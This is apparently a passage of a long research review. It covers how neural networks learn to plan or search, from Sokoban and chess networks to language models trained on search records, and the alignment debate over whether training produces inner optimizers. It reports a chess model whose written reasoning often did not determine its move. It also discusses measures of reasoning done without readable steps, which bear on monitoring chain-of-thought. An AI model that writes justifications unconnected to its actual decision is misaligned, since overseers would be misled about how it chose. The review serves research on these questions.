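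In one 20×20 level, a route growing backward from the target went up from a junction, turned and hit a wall. The route then weakened back to the junction, where a different turn led to the box. When the researchers forced the numbers at the wall to be positive, the network kept the failed route and tried to connect it through the wall. Across 512 levels, this intervention prevented the weakening in 85% of cases in the long-term channels and 49% in the short-term ones.

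This account of the mechanism also suggested a way to help the network solve larger levels. The network had trained only on 10×10 boards, counting the walls, and on larger boards its routes faded before they reached the other end. It could solve zigzag levels up to 15×15. After the researchers multiplied the weights that maintain and extend routes by 1.2, it solved them up to 25×25. For boards of a different size, they also had to replace the part of the network that outputs moves. The network still failed on much larger levels, and increasing the weights further could leave it stuck on a bad route.

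Four other networks, trained from different random starting weights, developed similar channels and weights for extending routes.

### Which parts of a search does it have?

The weights that extend routes are part of a *world model*, since they encode where a box ends up after a push and that boxes can't go through walls. They work one square at a time. None of these studies found a representation of the whole board as it would look after several pushes.

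An *evaluator* is harder to identify. The 2024 paper looked for a value attached to each plan and didn't find one. The later paper argues that the activations of the route channels act as values, because targets strengthen a route and obstacles weaken it. But these values don't measure how many points a route would earn. Taufeeque and colleagues gave the network two unfinished routes, one of 13 moves and one of 7, each with two squares missing. It chose the longer one. When the longer route had three squares missing and the shorter one had two, it chose the shorter. The network normally chooses short routes because they connect first, and it doesn't compare their lengths.

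The Sokoban network provides much better evidence for a *selection loop* than Leela's network, where lookahead sometimes fails to determine the move. Two routes can be active at once, and competition between directions repeatedly strengthens one and suppresses the other. In a level with two equally good routes, removing the weights that produce this competition left both active. This answers part of the doubt, labelled "low confidence" in the 2024 paper, about whether the network searches at all.

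However, the network selects among directions at a square and, through them, routes for a box. Nobody has shown that it compares complete solutions for all four boxes. The later paper can't explain how the network decides when to switch from one box to another, although the order of the boxes is much of what makes Sokoban difficult. In one simple level, the agent kept trying to put two boxes on the same target, a plan that a search over complete solutions would reject.

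So the network searches for routes using a partial world model and a crude evaluator, but this search is part of a larger decision process that remains unexplained. The later paper goes further and calls the network a mesa-optimizer, which is right only if activation spreading from the target squares counts as an explicitly represented objective. The experiments changed the walls, the number of boxes and the size of the board, but the goal was always to get boxes onto targets. Moving the targets doesn't test whether that goal can be replaced, because their positions varied throughout training. A stronger test would be to reward the network for something new, such as keeping boxes off the targets, and see whether changing a small part of the network is enough to redirect its planning.

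### Conditions that differ from chess

The Sokoban agents and Leela's T82 network differ in several ways that might affect whether a network learns to plan.

| | Sokoban DRC | Leela's T82 |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | three layers, run three times per move, with memory between moves | 15 layers, run once per move |
| Irreversible errors | common, and often fatal to the level | common, but search avoided many of them in the training games |
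| Training situations | 900,000 generated levels | positions from self-play games |
| Source of training | points earned by the network's own play | visit shares from a search, and game results |

A network can use repeated computation to extend a route, but it may not need repetition to form a plan. Bush and colleagues found similar arrows in a 24-block ResNet, which has no memory and runs once per move. Its plan for the boxes became clearer up to about the tenth block, and its plan for the agent up to about the sixteenth, so successive layers may partly replace repeated computation. Taufeeque and colleagues also found a plan in a ResNet, but that network solved 59% of medium levels, compared with 77% for their DRC.

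Memory between moves contributes more to the benefit from waiting than repetition within a move does. When Bush and colleagues gave two DRCs five thinking steps, the one with nine layers and no repetition within a move solved 5.3% more of the medium levels, while the one with a single layer repeated nine times solved only 0.8% more. A ResNet can't benefit from waiting because it keeps no memory between steps.

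Irreversible errors plausibly make planning worthwhile, and the premature pushes show how. Chess has irreversible errors too, so they can't explain the difference alone. In T82's training, the search prevented many of these errors, while the Sokoban network had to avoid them itself or lose points.

Varied levels make it harder to succeed by memorizing solutions. Guez and colleagues found that networks trained on only 1,000 levels did worse even on those levels, perhaps because they had fewer easy levels to learn from at the start. But the researchers measured only performance, so it isn't known whether those networks planned less.

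T82 developed some lookahead while learning from search results, so a network doesn't have to train without search to develop it. MuZero's distilled policy solved fewer Sokoban levels than DRC, but their networks and training methods differed, so the results don't show that learning from points is better than learning from a search.

Sokoban also suits DRC's design unusually well. Boxes move between neighbouring squares, as does most of the information in the network. In chess, by contrast, a move can cross the whole board and the opponent can interfere with any plan. Bush and colleagues found evidence of planning in a DRC that plays Mini PacMan, but that is another maze game on a grid.

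We can't tell which of these conditions matters from a detailed study of one architecture on one family of puzzles. A more informative experiment would train the same DRC to imitate a Sokoban solver on the same levels, then look for the same channels. If they appeared, this would show that a network can still have a reason to plan when it learns from a search.

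## Language models: copying the answer of a search or copying the search itself

AlphaZero's training labels leave out nearly everything the search did, so the network has to learn its own way of predicting the result. Researchers can instead log each step of a search and train a language model to write out such a log before it answers. Given a new problem, the model then carries out its own search in text.

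The arithmetic game Countdown shows the difference. Suppose the player has to combine 74, 24, 36 and 44 to make 18. One answer is 74 + 24 = 98, 36 + 44 = 80, 98 − 80 = 18. A search might first try 44 − 36 = 8, which leaves 74, 24 and 8. No combination of those makes 18, so the search has to go back. Unlike the answer, a record of the search includes this failed attempt.

Copying the answer: learn p(answer | problem)

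Copying the record: learn p(record | problem) × p(answer | problem, record)

A model trained to copy the answers found by search can answer without searching, because the searching was already done to produce its training data. A model trained to copy records of searches learns how to search, but it must still carry out a new search for each problem by writing it out in tokens.

### Mazes, Sokoban and Countdown

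In *Chain of Thought Imitation with Procedure Cloning*, Yang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022) trained a convolutional network to copy breadth-first search through mazes. This search spreads out from the agent one step at a time until it reaches the goal, then traces the path back. After each step, the researchers saved a map of the squares reached so far, the move that reached each one, and any squares on the path back. The network learned to predict each map from the one before. In a new maze, the program applied the network repeatedly until the path back reached the agent's square, then played the move marked there.

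In the best case, this network solved every new maze. A network trained only on the correct moves solved nearly all its training mazes but none of the new ones at the largest size, 32×32. A third network learned to predict the saved maps as a side task but didn't use them to choose its moves, and it did no better in the large mazes. So the benefit came from carrying out the search steps, and more detailed labels alone weren't enough. The student could not outperform its teacher, because breadth-first search already finds the shortest path.

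The same researchers also copied MCTS in MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. A whole search tree was hard to turn into a training sequence, so they saved only the best sequence of moves the search had found, recorded as its final screen followed by the moves in reverse order. This student did outperform its teacher when the researchers made the games harder or made them randomly repeat the previous action. But the teacher had planned in games without randomness, and Yang and colleagues say it would have needed extensive tuning to handle it. The student also learned only the chosen plan, not the alternatives the search had rejected.

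*Beyond A** (Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) trained transformers from scratch, some on complete records of A* searches and others on the solutions alone. A* always continues from the candidate position with the lowest sum of the distance travelled to reach it and the estimated distance remaining. Each record listed every position A* added to its candidates and every position it finished with, along with both distances, and ended with the shortest solution.

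In mazes, the records helped most when there were few training examples. For more than 90% of the test mazes, the models reproduced records thousands of tokens long without error. The researchers then tested the approach on 200 new Sokoban puzzles.

| Parameters | Training text | Solved | Solved in the fewest moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 million | solutions only | 90.3% | 86.8% |
| 45 million | search records | 92.5% | 90.8% |
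| 45 million | search records, then three rounds of its own shorter ones | 95.5% | 93.7% |
| 175 million | solutions only | 95.7% | 90.0% |
| 175 million | search records | 95.2% | 93.2% |
| 757 million | solutions only | 96.5% | 92.2% |

The model in the third row is Searchformer. Lehnert and colleagues made it by having the 45-million-parameter model write 32 searches for each training puzzle. They kept the shortest search that ended in an optimal solution, if it was shorter than the original record, and trained the model on the new collection. After three rounds, its searches were on average 26.8% shorter than A*'s on the test puzzles it solved optimally.

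Searchformer therefore took fewer search steps than its teacher, A*, but its solutions were no better, since A* always finds an optimal one. It didn't save computation either, because every token of a written search takes a pass through the network, while A* needs only a few simple operations per step. It did about as well as a network 17 times its size that had learned only solutions, so a large enough network could get most of the benefit of the written search without writing the search out.

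In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) deliberately trained a language model on searches that contained mistakes and often failed. They wrote 12 simple search strategies for Countdown and recorded 500,000 searches, of which only 57% reached the target. They trained a second model on a correct solution to each of the same problems. The model trained on searches solved 51.3% of new problems, while the model trained on solutions solved 25.7%, although it had seen nearly twice as many correct solutions.

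At this stage the model was slightly worse than the average of the 12 strategies it learned from. Unlike them, it had to do the arithmetic itself, and it made about two errors per search. Gandhi and colleagues then let it generate its own searches and trained it on the successful ones. Models given this training, or a second kind of further training, solved about 4% of 10,000 problems that none of the 12 strategies could solve.

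So the students solved some problems that their teachers did not, but the teachers were weak. They failed because their rules of thumb discarded the branches that led to solutions. Four numbers allow 24 possible first steps, 12 second steps and 4 third steps, or 1,152 sequences in all, and a program that tried every one would solve every problem in the set.

Written searches don't always make good training text. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* compared several kinds of text for teaching chess to a language model with 7 billion parameters. The model got worse when it was trained on text that described a search in full sentences, including the lines the search abandoned. Unlike the A* records, this text consisted mostly of stock phrases. After a little training, a small model could predict 71% of its tokens with near certainty, compared with 29% when the text gave only the best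 move. Every experiment had the same token budget, so the written searches contained fewer moves and evaluations to learn from.

### Board-game searches as lessons in reasoning

These models worked only on the kind of problem they had trained on. In *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (September 2026), Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues asked whether records of board-game searches could make general language models better at unfamiliar games and at mathematics.

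They trained an expert, a small relative of MuZero, by self-play for each of four games: Connect Four, Domineering, a simplified Othello and Tic-Tac-Chess. Each expert then played both sides of new games, searching with 50 simulations per move. These games began with up to eight random moves for variety. This produced 15,600 training examples. In four-fifths of them the task was to choose a move, and in the rest it was to answer a simple question about the board, such as which moves were legal.

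The text records little of the search. It gives the chosen move, at most one alternative (the one with the most visits) and at most one reply by the opponent. (Another list of settings in the paper allows three alternatives and a depth of five.) The alternative appears only if the search valued the chosen move at least 0.05 higher, or if the chosen move led to a better final result. A program replays each line under the rules of the game and discards any it can't reproduce. The text leaves out visit counts, value estimates and the order in which the search considered moves. Unlike the Countdown records, it contains no dead ends followed by backtracking. A model trained on it learns to justify a decision the search has already made, which is closer to copying an answer than to copying a search.

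Molfetta and colleagues used this text in two ways. The first was ordinary fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce the text. The second was *on-policy self-distillation*, in which the student receives only the board and writes its own response. A frozen copy of the model also receives the search record and computes probabilities for each next token of that response. Training moves the student's probabilities towards those of the frozen copy. The student therefore learns from the kind of text it will later produce, which avoids the mismatch that Leela's policy has when it trains on positions from games between searching players.

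A comparison experiment used the same self-distillation with moves and short justifications from a player that follows fixed rules and never searches. In the table, "mathematics" is the average score on six benchmarks, and "games" is the win rate across 15 games not used in training.

| Model | Test | Before | Fine-tuning on search text | Self-distillation, rule-based player | Self-distillation, search |
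|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | mathematics | 24.1 | 30.3 | 33.9 | 36.6 |
| | games | 15% | 20% | 35% | 45% |
| Qwen3-8B, written reasoning off | mathematics | 48.3 | 46.8 | 51.0 | 51.4 |
| | games | 45% | 55% | 45% | 55% |
| Qwen3-8B, written reasoning on | mathematics | 74.9 | 75.4 | 74.9 | 75.0 |
| | games | 53.7% | 16.4% | 55.8% | 62.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | mathematics | 19.5 | 20.2 | 19.3 | 19.2 |
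| | games | 45% | 45% | 50% | 50% |

The paper emphasizes the first model, whose mathematics score rose by 12.5 points. But the rule-based player produced a gain of 9.8 points without any search. Most of the gain must have come from something the two versions share, such as practice in giving a short reasoned answer in the required format. With the other models, the search raised scores by between −0.1 and 0.4 points more than the rules did.

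Even the remaining 2.7 points are uncertain. Elsewhere in the paper, the same training setup scores 31.9 instead of 36.6 under different evaluation settings, a larger difference of 4.7 points. The two versions also used different board positions. Most of the win rates in the games are multiples of five percentage points, which suggests about 20 games per model, so the difference between 35% and 45% would be two games.

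The results are better evidence for self-distillation than for search. In the model that normally reasons in writing, fine-tuning on the search text cut the share of legal moves from 100% to 31%, while self-distillation left it at 100%. The researchers also compared the students' moves with those from a new search by the experts. Wins were more common when the moves agreed, as expected if the experts play well. The researchers report no games between a student and its teacher, so it isn't known whether any student plays better than its teacher.

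### One chess model with and without a search

*Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways of using the same network, a transformer with 2.7 billion parameters trained entirely on text about chess and three other games. Given a chess position, the network writes a list of legal moves with a winning chance for each, followed by the best move. Stockfish supplied the values for training. The network can also write out the board that results from a move, so it serves as both a world model and an evaluator.

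On its own, the model was rated 2,923, about the same as the ChessBench 270M model on this scale. The researchers then ran an ordinary MCTS program that used the model, rather than a chess engine, to generate moves, values and new boards.

| Simulations per move | Elo | Gain over the model alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,923 | – |
| 100 | 2,988 | 65 |
| 250 | 3,088 | 165 |
| 500 | 3,131 | 208 |
| 1,000 | 3,157 | 234 |
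| 2,000 | 3,209 | 286 |

Stockfish at its highest setting was rated 3,474, so the model with 2,000 simulations was still 265 points weaker. The ratings also don't account for how long the model takes to move, and with a search it would be far too slow for the blitz games on which the scale is based.

For the third version, Schultz and colleagues continued training the model on a mixture in which 40% of the examples were written search trees, with positions evaluated by Stockfish. The model first rates all the moves. It then writes out the positions after the best few, rates the replies, and carries the results back to the original moves. The prompt sets how many branches to follow and how deep. In a sample of 5,980 positions, the model wrote a tree of the requested shape 99.6% of the time. In one example, it first rated a move to d6 highest, then looked one step further along three lines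 and switched to a capture on g6, the only winning move.

The model performs this entire explicit search without an outside program. Its play improved as the tree grew, up to four branches and a depth of two. The paper shows the improvement only in a graph, so the size of the gain can't be compared precisely with the gains from MCTS. In these tests, the researchers stopped each game once one side was 12 pawns ahead, because the model tended to move its pieces aimlessly in winning positions.

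Ye and colleagues looked for something between a single pass and a written tree. Their model uses *discrete diffusion* to predict the next four moves (counting both sides) and the positions between them, instead of writing them from left to right. It starts with every future token blank and fills them in over 20 passes. After each pass, it keeps the tokens it is most confident about and blanks the rest, so it can change its first move after predicting what would follow. The table shows results after training on 100,000 games.

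| Player | Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Policy, one pass | 1,467 | 20.8% |
| Policy and value networks with 100 MCTS simulations | 1,469 | 20.7% |
| Diffusion model | 1,995 | 58.5% |
| Stockfish (the teacher) | 2,689 | 99.1% |

The comparison with MCTS is weak evidence against explicit search, because this search relied on a poor value network. Comparisons between versions of the model are more useful. Trained on a tenth of the games, the one-pass policy matched Stockfish's move 22% of the time. A diffusion model that predicted future moves without the positions between them matched it 15% of the time, and one that predicted both moves and positions reached 41%. An ordinary left-to-right transformer trained on the same moves and positions reached 27%. So the improvement depended on representing future positions and on being able to revise the predicted line.

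The paper calls this implicit search, but the model's training text contains only Stockfish's best line, without rejected alternatives or scores. The results are evidence that the model looks ahead, but it is an open question whether it compares several lines as it fills in the blanks.

### Reinforcement learning as a kind of expert iteration

Most problems that people give to language models come without records of search, but a program can check the final answer to many of them. Researchers then usually do much as Gandhi and colleagues did with Countdown: they sample several solutions to each problem, keep those with the right answer, train the model on them and repeat. Gandhi and colleagues call this expert iteration. The expert here is the model plus repeated sampling and a checker, whereas in Hex it was the network plus a tree search. In both cases, the network learns to imitate the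 improved version of itself.

If the model learns the kept solutions perfectly, the new probability of each method of solution is

new probability = old probability × method's success rate / overall success rate

Three hypothetical methods have the same starting numbers as the moves in the Hex example, with probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 and success rates of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.6.

| | A | B | C | Overall success |
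|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 15% |
| After one round | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 30% |
| After two rounds | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.80 | 50% |
| After three rounds | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 58% |

A tree search with 100 simulations went from 0.15 to 0.49 in its first round. Filtering is slower because each round multiplies the odds of C against A by only six, the ratio of their success rates. Drawing more samples reduces noise but doesn't increase this factor, whereas a longer tree search moves further from the prior.

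Many reasoning models learn by policy gradient instead of filtering. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method behind the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, samples a group of answers to each question and gives each one an advantage:

advantage = (answer's reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of eight answers are correct and a correct answer earns 1, the correct ones get a score of +1.73 and the others −0.58. Training makes every token in an answer more or less probable according to that answer's score. This method belongs to the same family as REINFORCE, which did worse than expert iteration in Hex. It plausibly works better here because a pretrained language model can already solve some of the problems when training starts.

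The analogy with AlphaZero fails in several ways. Sampling whole answers doesn't compare alternatives partway through, so training has the same weaknesses as REINFORCE in Hex. It penalizes the good steps in failed solutions, and it can't reinforce a solution the model never samples. If the model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, 64 samples have only a 6% chance of containing a success. But a checker can be exact, whereas a value network only estimates. Even an exact check of the answer doesn't establish that the reasoning was sound.

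AlphaZero's policy learns the conclusion of a search and can then play without searching, whereas a reasoning model learns to produce the text that led to the answer and has to write such text again for every new question. If the model tries several approaches in that text and backtracks from dead ends, it has learned something like the Countdown searches, although nobody wrote a search for it to copy.

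*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports that reinforcement learning on checked answers, with no worked examples of reasoning, raised an early version of the model from 15.6% to 71.0% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. The company also tried MCTS but had little success, because text has far more possible continuations than a chess position and a good value model was hard to train.

DeepSeek then used the finished model as a teacher, training smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them containing written reasoning with a checked answer. In the best-known comparison, a student with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on AIME, below the teacher's 79.8%. The same base model reached only 47.0% when trained with reinforcement learning instead. As in board games, copying good solutions took less compute than discovering them, but here the student learned to copy the written reasoning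 as well as the answer.

A language model can write out reasoning that doesn't determine its answer. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, a chess model first trained to name the best move immediately did very well after reinforcement learning, but the paper reports that its final move often didn't follow from its reasoning. A model first trained on lines of four to six half-moves did about as well, and its reasoning usually matched its move. The first model may have been choosing its move internally and writing a justification for it, in which case the apparent search in its text had little to do with the decision.

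### Answers with no written steps

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so if it has to answer immediately, any chain of reasoning must fit into one pass through them. When it writes intermediate steps, it reads them back in and goes through all its layers again. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* develops a measure of this limit, the longest chain of computation that doesn't pass through something people can read. The measure describes what a model's design allows, and finding out how much of that the model uses requires tests.

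One common test asks questions that require a model to combine two facts. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, by Yang, Kassner and colleagues, gives the example of naming the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could work out the year and then recall the host, or it could answer "United States" because the actress's name often appears near that country's. The paper therefore excludes questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in the training data. On the remaining questions, the best models still did well when the intermediate answer was a country, but very badly when it was a year.

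*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) rules out recall more strictly by training models on invented facts. Without writing out the steps, the models failed to combine two invented facts but could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one, which they can't have done by remembering the answer. So models can sometimes combine facts in a single pass, though less reliably than their scores on familiar facts suggest.

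Later models do better. Ryan Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* tested models on questions that chain real facts, such as which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death (he died at 86, and element 86 is radon). Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in late 2025, answered 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step ones. Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and 7%. With the extra step, Gemini's accuracy fell by a little under half and Opus 4's by more than three-quarters.

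In a December 2025 post, Greenblatt measured the difficulty of math problems by how long people take to solve them, and estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, answering immediately, could solve half of the competition problems that take a person about three and a half minutes. A model estimated the human times, so the figure is rough.

Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* extended this approach to many more kinds of question. The length of tasks that models can complete without written steps has been doubling about half as fast as the length of software tasks they can complete with written steps. Redwood Research's explanation is that most progress since GPT-4 has come from written reasoning. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that the ability to reason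 without writing closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text.

A correct answer with no written steps doesn't show that the model searched internally. It may have recalled the answer or recognized a familiar type of problem, and Redwood Research acknowledges that some of its questions test factual recall. The questions about invented facts rule out recall, but they test only whether a model can follow a chain. Going from a person to an age to an element doesn't require comparing alternatives, so a model could do it perfectly without a selection loop.

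Chess does involve alternatives, but good play alone doesn't show whether a model is searching there either. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* quotes an estimated rating of around 1,700 for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, an older OpenAI model, when it simply predicts the next move. The model could play at that level using stored patterns, lookahead or a small search. To tell these apart, researchers would have to examine and alter the model's activations, as they have begun to do with the Sokoban networks.

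## Does cheap amortization remove the pressure to build an inner optimizer?

The Sokoban network learned a partial search when trained only on points, while T82 learned lookahead but perhaps not search. AI alignment researchers have argued since 2019 about which outcome to expect from training in general. Those who expect inner optimizers stress that search can handle situations nobody prepared for. Sceptics answer that when a network has little computation per decision, search is not the best use of it.

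### The case for a learned search

Hubinger and colleagues give two main reasons why training might favour a network that searches. One is generalization, since a search only has to deal with the situation that comes up. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining candidate policies, and imagine an environment with N different instances that each need a policy of their own. Training has P bits to spend. It spends f(x) of them on building a search that contributes x bits to whichever instance comes up, and divides the rest among all N. The best amount of search is

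x* = the x that maximizes (P − f(x))/N + x

They leave f open. For illustration, suppose that P is 1,000 and that an x-bit search costs x² bits to build.

| Instances | Bits from search | Bits from tuning, per instance | Total | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 97.5 | 102.5 | 100 |
| 40 | 20 | 15 | 35 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 31.6 | 0 | 31.6 | 1 |

According to a footnote in the paper, x has a ceiling because a network can do only a limited amount of computation. Even with a ceiling of 5 bits, search would still supply 5 of the 6 available bits at N = 1,000, so a tight limit on search doesn't refute the argument.

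Hubinger and colleagues say their toy model makes questionable assumptions, and the success of distillation suggests that the weaker one is that every instance needs a completely distinct policy. In the stone game, the remainder rule covers every pile, so N is effectively 1 however many piles there are. Chess is somewhere between having one rule for every position and needing a distinct policy for each. The ChessBench network solved thousands of puzzles it had never seen, so what it learned from one position must have helped with many others.

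Their other reason to expect an inner optimizer is compression. Training tends to favour simple functions, and a search can be a short description of complicated behaviour. For example, a path-finding algorithm is shorter than a list of every turn through a long enough maze, so a training method that favoured short descriptions might produce a solver for all mazes after training on only that maze.

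The paper qualifies both arguments. A penalty on running time should make mesa-optimizers less likely, because precomputed rules of thumb are faster. Memory between steps should make them more likely, because it gives a computation more time to finish. The paper also grants that for many networks of 2019, tuned heuristics were the better choice, since developers used far more computation to train networks than to run them. Chess, Go and shogi were the exceptions. Hubinger and colleagues thought that if a plain DQN (a network that learns the value of each action from rewards) could learn to play chess well, it would plausibly have to do something like a tree search internally.

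Distilled networks now play chess well, and nobody has found a tree search inside one. This counts somewhat against the prediction, but the networks learned from searches or engines instead of rewards, and the experiments haven't ruled out that they compare lines of play in parallel. The Sokoban network is closer to the case the paper describes, although it plays a different game, and it did learn to search over routes.

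Hubinger and colleagues also suggest that building a search into a system may reduce the benefit of learning one. In AlphaZero-style training, a built-in search can also increase that benefit. The tree search compares moves during play, so the network doesn't have to, but the network is also trained to predict the search's result, and it can do that better by looking ahead. T82 learned to look ahead even though its developers built it to work inside a search.

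The argument still appears in recent work. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) restates it for any flexible model trained by gradient descent, including models that predict the next word, and contrasts searching for a good answer with memorizing one for each situation. *Institutional AI* (2026), a governance paper, calls mesa-optimization likely in capable systems. It argues that as environments become more varied, encoding a policy directly would take exponentially more parameters than encoding a search.

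Besides memorizing or searching, though, a network can learn patterns that apply to many situations. Lehnert and colleagues found that in Sokoban, a transformer trained only on solutions needed about 17 times as many parameters to match one that wrote out its search. Search saved parameters here, but they didn't measure how the ratio grows as problems get harder, which is what the exponential claim is about.

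### Search on a fixed budget

Ivan Vendrov (2022) disputes the compression argument in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*. Short programs can be very slow. Bogosort, which shuffles a list until it is in order, may be the shortest sorting program. Human programmers like short programs because their own time usually costs more than the computer's. Gradient descent, the standard training method, instead adjusts the numbers in a computation of fixed size. In Vendrov's example, that computation has at most 50 sequential steps, each with 100 million multiplications and additions. A shorter program has no advantage within those limits, and every candidate the network evaluates uses computation that could have gone into a better policy.

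Chess ratings allow a rough check of Vendrov's argument. Running the new Leela network once for every legal move, instead of following its policy, took 20 times the computation and added 92 Elo points. The ChessBench models gained 40 to 55 points with each doubling in size, so making a network 20 times larger might add 170 to 240. A tree search of 400 simulations added 566 points to T82's policy, while a network 400 times larger would gain 350 to 475 at the same rate. The networks differ in design, and the trend is unreliable that far out. Still, the results fit the argument. Trying each move once adds less than a larger network would for the same computation, and the search that adds more is far too big for one pass. An internal search could need less computation than these external ones, however, because its candidates could share most of it.

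Vendrov makes an exception for domains with few regularities to exploit, such as randomly generated mazes, where search is efficient compared with the alternatives. The later work on Sokoban supports this exception. Vendrov's argument also covers only selection among candidates, so it doesn't rule out networks that steer towards a goal in other ways.

Human beings are the usual example of an inner optimizer, since evolution selected for offspring and produced animals that plan for other things. Vendrov replies that evolution has to fit its designs into a small genome, which favours compact algorithms, while gradient descent sets every weight directly, a difference Hubinger and colleagues had already noticed. *Against Yudkowsky's evolution analogy for AI x-risk* similarly argues that deep learning lacks the properties that led natural selection to produce an inner optimizer. One commenter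 on Vendrov's post doubts that the genome matters so much, because planning is useful whatever produced it. For example, planning lets people build a steam engine without generations of selection for better steam engineers. Vendrov credits culture more, because it lets people accumulate knowledge without each of them being especially good at search.

Millidge, who drew the distinction between direct and amortized optimization, reached a similar conclusion by considering network architecture. Ordinary training fits a function to data, so the networks it produces are amortized optimizers by default. The best-fitting function might still contain a direct optimizer. Millidge thought this would be difficult for networks with a fixed number of layers, no recurrence and no support for branching, but was uncertain and expected that larger networks or new designs might change that.

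A commenter thought even this was too confident, arguing that nobody knows what architecture direct optimization needs. The commenter said that the idea that it needs iteration comes from programs that search graphs, and that feed-forward networks (those without loops) can compute a very large range of functions. Later experiments give this some support. The chess networks T82 and BT4 work out several moves in parallel, and a ResNet without memory formed plans in Sokoban. The commenter also thought that language models' skill at imitating goal-directed people was a sign that the models search. Another commenter replied that, after so much training, heuristics might produce the same behaviour.

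### Search without listing candidates

John Wentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search*, objected that sceptics were picturing a crude kind of search that lists possible plans and scores them. Someone planning a trip to the grocery store instead picks a time first, because free time is scarce and shops are plentiful, and then picks whichever shop is nearby. Wentworth defines general-purpose search by what it accomplishes, as a process that takes a problem or goal from a wide range and returns a plan that does well on it.

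Such a process can generate its own shortcuts. If you ignore the walls of a maze, the best path is a straight line, and you can use the length of that line to decide which corridors to try first. The same method of ignoring some constraints works for many kinds of problem, and the resulting shortcuts tend to depend more on the environment than on the goal. Searches also contain smaller searches. A route from Los Angeles to Seattle may include one from Los Angeles to Sacramento, so a single module that accepts any start and destination can run both searches. Wentworth concludes that training should favour a search whose goal is an input, which someone could then change.

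In the comments, Vendrov conceded that general methods for producing shortcuts are a strong reason to expect inner algorithms resembling A*, and now considered such algorithms substantially more likely despite the computation they require. But the point about smaller searches applies only to recurrent networks, which can use the same weights repeatedly. *Searching for Search* (2022), a post from the alignment company Conjecture, explains that a transformer layer can't pass information back to itself, so if a search needs its evaluator at three stages, the network has to learn the evaluator three times in different layers. This makes the search less compact, and compactness was supposed to be its advantage.

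The dispute about compactness itself remained unsettled. Vendrov holds that gradient descent, with the usual penalty on large weights, favours small weights rather than short descriptions. If large models had short descriptions, Vendrov argued, people should be able to shrink GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100, but in practice they had managed only about two before performance dropped sharply. Lucius Bushnaq replied that a factor of two already means the weights can change in half of all possible directions without affecting the result, and that these directions needn't line up with individual parameters that someone could delete. Bushnaq also had some mathematics, unfinished at the time, suggesting that small weights and short descriptions might be much the same thing. Vendrov agreed that this would be decisive if it held up.

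Wentworth's definition is very broad. One commenter complained that it seems to include lookup tables, and another that it includes solving equations by inverting a matrix. Participants also disagreed about whether AlphaZero's policy network performs search. One thought it definitely does. Vendrov expected that it doesn't, but wondered whether a network trained to imitate a search might fail in similar ways on unfamiliar problems.

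The definition at least suggests testing a network by giving it a new goal. The chess transformer failed this test in Horde, and nobody has tried it on the Sokoban network, so the game experiments provide no example of general-purpose search in Wentworth's sense. They may also be the wrong place to look, since each network was trained for a single goal, and such training does little to favor networks that treat the goal as something that varies.

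A broad definition of search also weakens the negative results. *Searching for Search* points out that a chess player can search over threats instead of moves, because any good plan must deal with those threats. A probe for future moves could miss such a search.

### What the complexity results rule out

Complexity theory supports the view that amortization must eventually fall short, but only for problems that keep growing. In *Computing a Perfect Strategy for n×n Chess Requires Time Exponential in N*, Fraenkel and Lichtenstein (1981) extended chess to boards of any size and dropped the rule that allows a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. Deciding whether a player can force a win is then *EXPTIME-complete*, which means that it can be solved in exponential time and that every other problem solvable in exponential time can be translated into it. Some of those problems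 provably take longer than any fixed power of their size, so generalized chess does too.

Fraenkel points out in a 2006 article that nim, in which players remove stones from several heaps, can have more possible moves than chess and still has an easy winning strategy. The stone game also has one, the remainder rule. So the number of possible games isn't what makes chess hard, and the EXPTIME result is a much better reason to doubt that chess has an easy winning strategy.

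The theorem also limits how much computation distillation can save. Suppose someone trained a new value network for each board size, and both training and running it took time that grew only as a fixed power of n. If the networks judged every position correctly, this would solve generalized chess faster than the theorem allows. Distillation can move the exponential computation from play to training, but it can't eliminate it. A search that stops after a number of positions that grows only as a fixed power of n will also misjudge some positions on large boards.

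*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves a stricter limit for a single pass through a transformer. Because the number of layers is fixed, a longer input makes the computation wider but not deeper. If the precision of the network's numbers grows only logarithmically with input length, one pass can solve only problems in TC⁰. This class contains the problems solvable by circuits with a constant number of layers, a number of gates that grows polynomially with input length, and gates that can count. Under standard conjectures, this limit rules out exact solutions to general planning problems, among others.

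*Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the limit to transformers that use numbers far more precise than anyone would use in practice. The overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results still place transformers without written reasoning inside TC⁰, and that transformers that can write any number of intermediate steps can simulate any computer program.

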